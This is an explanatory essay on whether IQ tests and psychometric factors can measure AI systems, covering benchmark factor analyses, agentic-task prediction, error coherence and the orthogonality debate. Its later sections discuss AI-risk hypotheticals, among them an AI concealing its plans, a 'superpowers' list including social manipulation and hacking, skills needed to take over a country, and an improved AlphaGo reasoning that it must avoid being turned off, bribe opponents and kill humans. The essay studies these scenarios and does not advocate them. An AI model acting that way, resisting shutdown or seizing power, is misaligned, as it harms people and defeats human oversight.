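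Even so, the result is a problem for the view that a test measures the same thing in whoever takes it. By Borsboom's standard, a test is valid only if differences in the attribute it is meant to measure cause the differences in scores. When people try to continue the series 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, those who reason better are more likely to see that each number is double the last, minus one. The program got such questions right because a student had already done the reasoning when she looked through IQ tests and listed the usual patterns.

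An adult with an IQ of 96 can also follow a conversation, cook dinner and learn a new job. The program could do none of these things, so its score was evidence only that it could answer more questions of the same kind.

### No average machine

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computer scientists to enter their systems for a new battery of intelligence tests, which he and his colleagues would write. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that the Perl program had already made a start on the challenge. They agreed that the psychologists could easily write a test that it would fail, but programmers would then improve the program, and the psychologists would have to find new questions that were hard for machines. The result would resemble a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. A CAPTCHA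 separates people from machines, but it doesn't measure how intelligent people are.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's deeper objection is that machines have no norm group. Psychologists use the number of people who get a question wrong to work out how hard it is, and correlations across people to work out how strongly it depends on g. Both calculations need a population, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the idea of an average machine ridiculous. A programmer could build any number of machines that solve the hard questions and fail the easy ones.

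We also can't apply g loadings measured in humans to machines. Completing a series has a high g loading in people, yet the Perl program, a simple one, did it well. A high loading in people therefore doesn't show that a test is hard for anything that lacks general intelligence.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo wanted to calculate difficulty mathematically instead. Hernández-Orallo had already built such a test, the C-test. It rates the difficulty of a series by the length of the shortest program that generates it, which is also how Legg and Hutter rate the complexity of an environment. But the Perl program scored slightly better than humans on the C-test too. Measuring a question's difficulty precisely doesn't guarantee that a person or program that answers it has the ability we care about.

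### Ten thousand on digit span

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if it relates to the underlying property in the same way in both. On a digit-span test, adults can repeat about seven digits. Suppose that the standard deviation is 1.5, and put the result on the IQ scale:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (span − 7) / 1.5

Someone who repeats ten digits scores 130. The test measures her working memory, and people who can hold more in mind also tend to reason better, so we can infer something about her reasoning from the score. A phone that stores 1,000 digits and displays them again scores 10,030, but from this we can infer only that it can store a short file.

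Invariance can also fail among people. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) mentions two students who practiced digit span for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits. By the formula above, the student who reached 82 would have an IQ of 850. Such practice hardly transfers to anything else. In another study, training people on digits didn't even improve their memory for letters.

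One way to check for invariance is to compare results on individual questions. If a test measures the same thing in people and machines, a person and a machine with the same total score should have similar chances of answering each question correctly. If the machine solves puzzles that most people get wrong but fails ones that nearly every child can do, equal totals don't mean the same thing.

### Language models take the tests

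Nobody writes rules for number series into a language model, so its scores are harder to dismiss. In 2024 Isaac Galatzer-Levy and colleagues gave several models parts of the Wechsler adult scale. Most models scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory and the 98th for verbal comprehension, or IQs of at least 139 and 131. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, the models that could process images scored between the 0.1st and 10th percentiles, or IQs of 54 to 81.

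People almost never have such a profile. Gignac and Szodorai report that broad abilities typically correlate at about 0.60 to 0.65. At 0.6, the gap between two of a person's scores has a standard deviation of

15 × √(2 − 2 × 0.6) ≈ 13.4 points

so a gap of 50 points in favor of verbal comprehension would occur in about 1 person in 10,000. The models had gaps of at least that size. Averaging the scores into one IQ would make as much sense as averaging the temperatures of an oven and a freezer.

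Later results on puzzles like those used by Mensa, the high-IQ society, show how much a model's score depends on exposure and format. The website Tracking AI gives models the Mensa Norway test, which is available online, and a similar test that has never been online. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the private one. Part of that gap may reflect a difference in difficulty, but we would expect a gap of roughly this size if the model had seen the public puzzles, or discussions of them, in training.

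An older OpenAI model, o1 Pro, scored 122 on the public test when it received the puzzles as descriptions in words, and 86 when it received the pictures. Difficulty reading images partly explains the lower score. But the descriptions also gave the model some help, because whoever writes "a black circle in the top left corner" has already decided which features of the picture matter, which is part of solving the puzzle. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe similarly suspected that describing pictures in symbols would give their program too much help.

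Published IQs for language models also depend on how they are calculated. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) gave eight models IQs between 85 and 121. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 121.4, but a different statistical method gave it 80.7. An AI judge rated GPT-5's answers above Gemini's in all four abilities tested, but GPT-5 received an IQ of 100. Reddy concludes that human tests are fundamentally incompatible with language models. A simpler explanation is that the scoring was faulty, since one of the study's two marking methods gave every model 100% for knowledge while the other gave them between 25% and 62%.

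Even a reliable score matters only if it predicts something else. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. People often preferred the model with the lower puzzle score. People may prefer an answer for its charm, so this doesn't show that the puzzles fail to measure reasoning.

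Dhar and colleagues would drop the word "intelligence" and measure generality, meaning how well a model performs across many tasks and how its success changes with difficulty. Suppose two models each solve half of a set of problems. One solves all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, while the other solves half at every level. We can predict only the first model's failures from the problems' difficulty. Measuring generality is therefore useful to anyone deploying a model, but it doesn't settle which tasks to include.

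### A percentage of an educated adult

Companies and forecasters often talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, without saying how anyone would recognize it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and uses human psychometrics to make this precise. The paper adapts ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, each worth 10% of the total score, and divides them into narrower skills that a person can check by hand. An AI system's score is the share of these skills that it has, so calculating it doesn't require a population of machines for comparison.

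| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Both models got full marks for the text-based part of working memory, but GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning on new problems. In people these abilities share about half their variance, so an excellent working memory rarely goes with very poor reasoning, and GPT-4's combination of the two is an example of a failure of measurement invariance.

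The zeros for storing memories are the most interesting result, because ordinary IQ tests barely measure this ability. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and he was never able to live on his own, yet two years after the operation he had an IQ of 112. The tests didn't detect his problem because they measure differences among people who nearly all remember what they did yesterday. They also wouldn't detect the similar gap in a language model that starts each conversation afresh.

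Hendrycks and colleagues say that developers hide a model's lack of memory by letting it read a huge amount of text at once, so that it can consult its notes instead of remembering. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one fails on tasks that take weeks. If they are right, the lack of memory limits what a model can achieve. But it matters little to the model's ability to steer outcomes if the notes work.

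Most critics have objected to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the definition a flat checklist, because a system could earn 9 points for speed even if it couldn't retain anything new. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for the absence of another. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Averaging over a range of formulas, some more lenient than the geometric mean and some harsher, gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

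Penalizing a missing ability is reasonable, but the size of the penalty is arbitrary. If Fourati had replaced zeros with 0.1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 31%. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a total score can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

The weights are a different problem for arguments about AI risk, because planning is worth 1% of the total, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. The example planning task is arranging a 14-day trip to three cities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. A model could therefore score 100% without ever having pursued a goal for a week.

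A model could also be dangerous with a much lower score. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and one that can acquire resources and defend its own existence. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still took its figures for fluid and crystallized ability from the 2025 scores, although GPT-5 was no longer a leading model by then.

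### Achievement or intelligence?

Gignac and Szodorai think most AI test scores measure achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity exercised through algorithms. They call success on familiar material achievement, or expertise if it is exceptional. They criticize Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence because it doesn't require the goals to be new.

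People who took the same 36-question matrix test three times, about 45 days apart, got roughly two more questions right each time. Other studies suggest that such gains come from familiarity with the format and better test-taking strategies, not from better reasoning. If two repetitions can distort a person's score, training on thousands of similar puzzles can distort a model's score far more, and developers had already trained models on matrix puzzles in this way. In 2024 Gignac and Szodorai concluded that AI systems had shown achievement and perhaps expertise, but that there was much less evidence of intelligence.

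The definition fits some human tests poorly. Gignac and Szodorai illustrate objective scoring with a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which nobody can answer without having met the word before. Yet vocabulary is one of the best single measures of g. They could reply that people rarely study for vocabulary tests, so their knowledge reflects how well they learned in ordinary life. But then the meaning of a score depends on whether the test-taker had special preparation, and a language model has had it for nearly everything.

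Open problems in mathematics are a much better test of novelty, because nobody can train a model on a proof that doesn't exist. One long-standing problem was to find how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers must grow with n. The school method takes about n³ steps. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the final answer to be 2. A model that only copied the opinions in its training data would have given that answer. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25, with the exponent formalized in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

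In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the previous three decades combined.

These goals were new to everyone, and computers could check many of the proofs line by line. So by Gignac and Szodorai's own definition, AI systems have shown intelligence in mathematics, and the 2024 conclusion no longer holds there. A model trained on most of the world's mathematics can be intelligent as well as expert. The mathematicians who failed to solve these problems were experts too, and we don't usually deny that a mathematician is intelligent because she has studied.

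The results are weaker evidence about steering in general. As on an IQ test, people had chosen the goals, it was clear what would count as success, and nobody was trying to stop the system from finding a proof. The definition also ignores efficiency, since a maximal capacity is the same whether a success takes one attempt or a million, while Yudkowsky's definition would take the number of attempts into account. A system can also be powerful without doing anything new, for example by using a familiar method to steal money from banks.

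### An IQ of 6,455

Bostrom thinks that if we somehow found out that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, according to the blog post *Superintelligence* (2020), which summarizes a chapter of his book. The AI might consist of special-purpose algorithms for answering standard test questions, like a much better version of the Perl program.

The number is about 424 standard deviations above the mean. On a normal curve, that is a rank of roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 39,000. The observable universe contains only about 10 to the power of 80 atoms, so no population could be large enough to give the rank a meaning. Most tests couldn't produce a score that high. On a 36-item matrix test with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 6, a machine would need more than 2,500 right answers.

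Digit span has no upper limit, so it can easily produce such a high score. By the formula above, a phone that repeats 643 digits has an IQ of 6,460. This makes Bostrom's example even stronger than he needed, because an ordinary phone could earn that score.

In the same chapter, he describes a dangerous AI by what it could do. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for a group reading the book, lists six "superpowers": improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers only if it is far better at that task than the rest of civilization combined. This still ranks the AI against others, but on tasks that would matter in a conflict.

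Measuring such skills directly avoids much of the trouble with IQ, since an evaluator can watch a system try to break into a practice network. But she can't test everything. To predict whether a system that hacks well could also talk an engineer into revealing a password, she would need to know whether machines with one skill tend to have the other. The guide raises a similar question about whether an agent could be good at predicting economies but not astronomical events.

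## Do AI systems have a general factor, and does it cover acting in the world?

An evaluator who has watched an AI system break into a practice network can use that to predict its other skills only if skills tend to go together in AI systems. Researchers check this with the method Spearman used on people, replacing the people with models and the mental tests with benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models. Each model is a row in a table, and each benchmark is a column. If the models that do best on law questions also tend to do best at programming, those two columns correlate positively. The general capability factor is the single factor that summarizes all these correlations across models, as g does across people.

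### One factor across many models

The usual starting point is a 2024 study of 591 language models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. As Krakauer reports, they analyzed the models' scores on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. They still thought the benchmarks measured achievement rather than intelligence. They compared the factor to crystallized ability and found little sign of fluid ability.

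Later studies found much the same. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. Across the 83 models in *AGC-Bench* (2026), one factor also accounts for 81.5% of the variance in creativity scores from six domains.

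The first component's share of the variance depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they agree, so these much higher percentages can't be compared directly with the 40–60% typical of g. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 62.5% with four tests and 52.5% with twenty. It is safer to compare average correlations, which are roughly 0.65 for Ilić and Gignac's 66% and 0.33 to 0.56 for a typical set of ten human tests. Skills are therefore more closely correlated among language models than among people, though the difference is smaller than the percentages suggest.

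In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modeling, rather than a single one. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results to studies that don't meet the method's preconditions, such as a set of tests broad enough to cover all the relevant abilities. Burnell's study also had only 29 models. Finding three factors is still compatible with finding a general one, because three correlated factors can have a general factor above them, as in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities.

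The general factor also depends on which AI systems are tested. These studies cover language models, which developers build to do many things. A chess engine would get full marks in chess and zero in law or programming. Adding a few hundred such specialized systems to the sample would weaken the factor or make it disappear.

### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer studied how the factor changes over time, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance.

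Much of that reflects progress over time, since later models are better at everything. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component then explained 77% of the variance, and all ten correlations were still positive, so a model that beats its contemporaries on one benchmark tends to beat them on the others.

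Krakauer also analyzed each period separately, on four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onward | 4 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% gave the paper its title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, but the last period has only four models, too few for a significance test. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous period, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance about one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce a share that high more often.

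A fall from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the two middle periods, is somewhat better evidence. Krakauer thinks it shows developers starting to specialize, but rising scores could also explain it. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models get nearly every arithmetic question right, the remaining differences are largely noise. Noise doesn't correlate with anything, so the factor would shrink even if nobody had specialized.

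Krakauer also argues that the factor hides trade-offs between skills, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative once Krakauer removed it. But removing a first component always makes the remaining correlations negative on average. With five equally correlated benchmarks, the average is exactly −1/4 whether or not models trade one skill for another, and Krakauer found −0.24. Even after the removal, competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

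### Why do the skills go together?

A wide range of release dates can turn a moderate correlation into a very high one. Suppose that two benchmarks measure the same ability, each with random error of 5 points. Across models from several years, ability might vary by 20 points, and the benchmarks would correlate at

20² / (20² + 5²) ≈ 0.94

Among models from the same few months, ability might vary by only 5 points, and the correlation would then be 0.5. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data, where one set of tests covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

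Model size is another common cause. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 models and 19 tasks to argue that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size, meaning the number of values adjusted during training. Scores on different tasks had an average correlation of 0.64. After Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well for their size on others.

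Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. A new statistical model that treats an AI system's size as a cause of its ability gave two large factors instead, with 41% and 36%. But unlike the ordinary analysis, the new model also assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. When Kearns kept the curve and left size out, the result was nearly the same, at 41% and 37%. The curve seems to have split the factor, with little effect from size.

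The large samples also contain fewer independent cases than their size suggests. Anyone can take a free model, train it a little further and submit the result to a public leaderboard, so many of the entries are near-copies. If a table held 500 versions of one weak model and 500 versions of a strong model that was better at everything, every pair of benchmarks would correlate at close to 1, even though the table held only two independent cases.

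Finally, models learn from much the same internet text, and their developers all try to raise the same well-known scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) describes two worlds in which this could produce a general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds, much as we can't use test scores to choose between the rival explanations of human g.

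The two worlds differ in how models perform on tasks that no developer has worked on. In a deep world, a model that improved at mathematics and coding would also get better at skills such as concealing its plans, even if nobody wanted it to. In a contingent world, such skills would lag until someone trained them, on purpose or by accident.

### Where agentic tasks fit

An agentic task requires an AI system to take many actions over time to reach a goal, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program. If the general factor covers these tasks too, then ordinary test scores are some evidence of how well a system can steer events toward a goal.

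The evidence from Epoch AI is mixed. The first component in its data accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. A benchmark of fixing real software problems had a weight of 0.23, not far below the 0.30 for graduate-level science questions. But the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights included none that involve operating a computer or doing office work. Computer-use and office-work benchmarks dominated the second component, on which agentic tasks had positive weights and tests of vision and very hard mathematics had negative ones. The models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence its name, "Claudiness".

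Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence for the contingent world. The second component was also only borderline significant.

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection in *PACE*. They wanted to avoid running agentic tests, which can cost thousands of dollars per model. They searched nearly 60,000 ordinary questions for small sets on which models' scores tracked their agentic results, and fitted a formula to predict those results. They then predicted each of 14 models' agentic scores using a formula fitted to the other 13. The predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average and correctly identified the better of two models about 85% of the time.

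This shows that answering questions and acting draw on much of the same ability, at least in software, since three of the four agentic benchmarks were about code. It doesn't show that a single factor is enough, because Song and colleagues chose different questions for each benchmark. Questions picked to predict programming performance could predict it well even if programming were a separate skill.

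In a simpler study, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine basic mental functions. Two of them require a series of moves. In one, the model opens boxes to find a hidden token and should avoid boxes that earlier moves have ruled out. In the other, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The third is a matrix test. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score on 11 standard benchmarks.

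The picture version of the matrix test was an exception, with a correlation of 0.09, although matrix tests are among the best measures of g in people. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. People and models also struggled with different parts of the box test. People forgot which boxes they had opened, while the models had a full record of their moves but failed to use it when the boxes appeared only as pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when it also received a description in words.

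A single scale fits even less well when people are scored alongside models. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index of general capability, which ranks models reasonably well. In 2026, researchers who added human test-takers to this kind of index found that most people did very well on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science, while many models did the opposite. Four scales, including one for agentic tasks, fitted the data much better than one. By August 2026, the best models were above every group of humans in scientific knowledge but only about level with a skilled non-specialist at agentic work. The scales are uncertain because 94% of the scores were missing and the method needed extra assumptions to produce a single answer.

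### Theorems and freelance jobs

If one factor covered everything, we would expect a system that can prove famous theorems to be good at ordinary paid work. djbinder's count of solved problems shows extraordinary AI progress in mathematics. Progress on paid work is also fast, but it started from a much lower level. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

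The best agent therefore still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten. Thirteen months earlier, the best agent fell short on more than 97 in 100. The odds of success rose 27-fold, from 1:39 to about 7:10. If they rose as much again by the end of 2027, the success rate would be about 95%, though two data points are a poor basis for a forecast.

Part of the gap comes from how we count success. A system with a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 100 attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out. A freelance client has no such checker and wants the first version to be right, so a system with the same 5% chance of success on the client's job fails 95% of the time.

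Long jobs also magnify small differences in reliability. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time. So a small improvement in a general ability could produce a sudden jump on the Remote Labor Index, and the gap between theorems and freelance work doesn't prove that the two need different abilities. But a freelancer has to work out what the client wants from a vague description, which could well be a separate skill. Proving a conjecture doesn't require it, because the conjecture states exactly what has to be proved.

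### Do more capable models stick to a goal?

An agent could be good at every step and still get nowhere because it keeps changing direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like random blunders. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

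Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the answer is C and a model chooses B every time, its error-incoherence is 0.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their failures became. Problem difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer runs were more incoherent than shorter ones even on the same problem, although they succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

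Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, it would be misleading to picture advanced AI as a machine that steers relentlessly toward a bad outcome.

The measure doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The coding results come from software tests that a program either passes or fails. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that passes a test 10% of the time has a bias² of 0.9², or 0.81, and a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.09/0.90, or 10%. If the model improves until it passes 90% of the time, its variance is still 0.09 but its bias² falls to 0.01, so its error-incoherence rises to 90%. On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the success rate, so a model can score as more "incoherent"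 because it has become far more effective.

This quirk doesn't explain the finding about longer runs, where success rates were similar. That finding seems solid for the models tested, but it concerns the assigned task. Even if a model consistently gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, that isn't evidence of a rival goal. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts reduces incoherence. This helps when someone can compare the answers before acting on them, but not when an agent has already done something it can't undo, such as sending an email.

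They also report a survey in which one group ranked animals, AI models, famous humans and organizations by intelligence and another group ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. This is weak evidence, since an ant may look more single-minded than a university just because it does fewer things.

The rise on the Remote Labor Index is better evidence about the kind of coherence that matters for steering. A model that lost track of its goal on most long jobs could not match a professional on 41% of them. But the rise shows only that newer models are better at keeping to goals that people give them, not whether they also have stable goals of their own.

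### One ability or a bundle?

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) sorts researchers into two camps. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity, and when larger models improve on many tasks, they see progress toward it. Pluralists think there are many capacities with no common measure, and see only improvement on particular benchmarks. According to the paper, realists worry mainly about superintelligence, while pluralists worry about different dangers in different fields.

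The blogger Scott Alexander is close to the realist end. He defends the general concept of intelligence by comparing it to strength. People can be strong in different ways, but measures of strength correlate, and the word is useful without any mysterious essence of strength. Scores on the math and verbal sections of the SAT likewise correlate, at 0.72. He thinks the general concept suits AI especially well because much of the progress came from making models larger and training them on more data, not from adding one skill at a time.

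A critic on the forum LessWrong answered with the example of a "football quotient". Among people, knowing the rules of football probably correlates with being able to play, since people who play learn the rules. GPT-4 might come in the top 1% on a written test about football, but it would score zero at playing. Human abilities correlate partly because nearly all humans have eyes, hands and a long-term memory, and AI systems can lack any of these.

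Vaniver, another LessWrong user, agreed that AI has no g factor apart from the amount of computation, but called that a huge exception. He also argued that the case for an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one, is only slightly weaker if intelligence is a bundle of abilities. He doesn't fit either of the two camps, because he is willing to treat intelligence as many things and still worries about superintelligence.

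He seems right about the intelligence explosion, since a system that designs better AI needs to be good at that work but not at football. Whether skills come bundled together does matter in scenarios that need many of them at once. Suppose that taking over a country requires five skills, and that a given AI has a 50% chance of having each. The chance that it has all five is 50% if the skills always come together, but only about 3% if they are independent.

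The same numbers bear on how much warning we would get. The 2023 post "There is no IQ for AI" argued that many people picture AI progress as a dial and expect to see it pass a clear danger mark in time to react. It pointed out that AI abilities had arrived in an order nobody expected. For example, models could write rhyming poems but failed to count the letter "i" in "inconspicuous". The post also said that there were no well-replicated correlations between AI skills, but the studies of hundreds of models have since found such correlations.

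One commenter noticed that a strong general factor would make warnings less likely. If all five skills arrive together, no AI has some of them without the rest. If they are independent, there is a 94% chance that an AI at this stage has at least one but not all, and someone may catch it misusing the ones it has.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) makes the most developed case against a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but argue that reducing it to one number requires arbitrary choices, because there is no neutral way to weight different goals and environments. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than most people at others. If they are right, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score is enough to show whether a system has great abilities.

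Their objection is stronger for some comparisons than for others. Suppose an older model scores 90, 80 and 10 on three tasks, a newer one scores 95, 90 and 40, and a person scores 50, 60 and 95. The newer model beats the older one however we weight the tasks, because it is better at all three. If the tasks count equally, it also beats the person, by 75 to 68. If the third task counts twice, the person wins by 75 to 66. The general capability factor makes it reasonable to say that this year's models are more intelligent than last year's, but whether they are more intelligent than we are depends on which tasks we care about.

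## Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

The argument that AI could be catastrophic needs machines that can outwit us at nearly everything and might want nearly anything. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that its defenders change what they mean by "intelligence" halfway through. They set the argument out as two premises and a conclusion:

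1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses a risk of human extinction.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Bostrom describes superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence. When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at choosing means to ends, which they call instrumental intelligence. If a key word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, but it doesn't follow that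 there are no dark feathers.

General intelligence presumably includes instrumental intelligence, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the part of a superintelligent mind that plans. Other parts might still affect the mind's goals.

### One meaning or the other

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the same meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. They think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful if both premises are about general intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals, and often do when two goals conflict. A woman whose parents raised her to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and decide to do something else. A machine that exceeds us in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

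If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would be dangerous. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than any human but is not dangerous, because it has no information about anything outside the board. To become a threat, it would have to take into account its electricity supply or its opponent's psychology. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame is the set of things that count as relevant to a problem. For example, a foot soldier looks for the best way to carry out an order, while a general may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

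Müller and Cannon then imagine a vastly improved program, AlphaGo+++. According to people who worry about AI, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly could not work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They see no reason why a machine that can realize that banks are relevant would never realize that its goal is open to question.

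Their own example suggests that an agent can move freely between frames without ever questioning its goal. The general reconsiders everything except whether to win the war.

### Thinking about a goal and wanting to change it

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways in which a superintelligent machine might keep a terrible goal, and thought human experience counted against them all. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, goes through the list with a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible:

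- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. He rejects this, because a machine that outdoes us at every kind of thinking can do this kind too.
- It might be able to reflect on them but never do so. He thinks it would constantly reconsider its instrumental goals, the steps toward its final goal. It would probably reflect on the final goal sometimes, though nobody knows how often.
- It might reflect on its final goal but not change it. This is what he expects in nearly every case.
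- It might change its goal but not act on the new one. He rejects this as a contradiction, because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

The machine needs a standard for "better" to decide whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. Its goal while deciding is still to make paperclips, so it judges each choice by how many paperclips would result. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal. Häggström gives one exception, in which a stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine switches to protecting ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the heap and every other paperclip in sight if it refuses. The machine would switch at once because switching leads to more paperclips.

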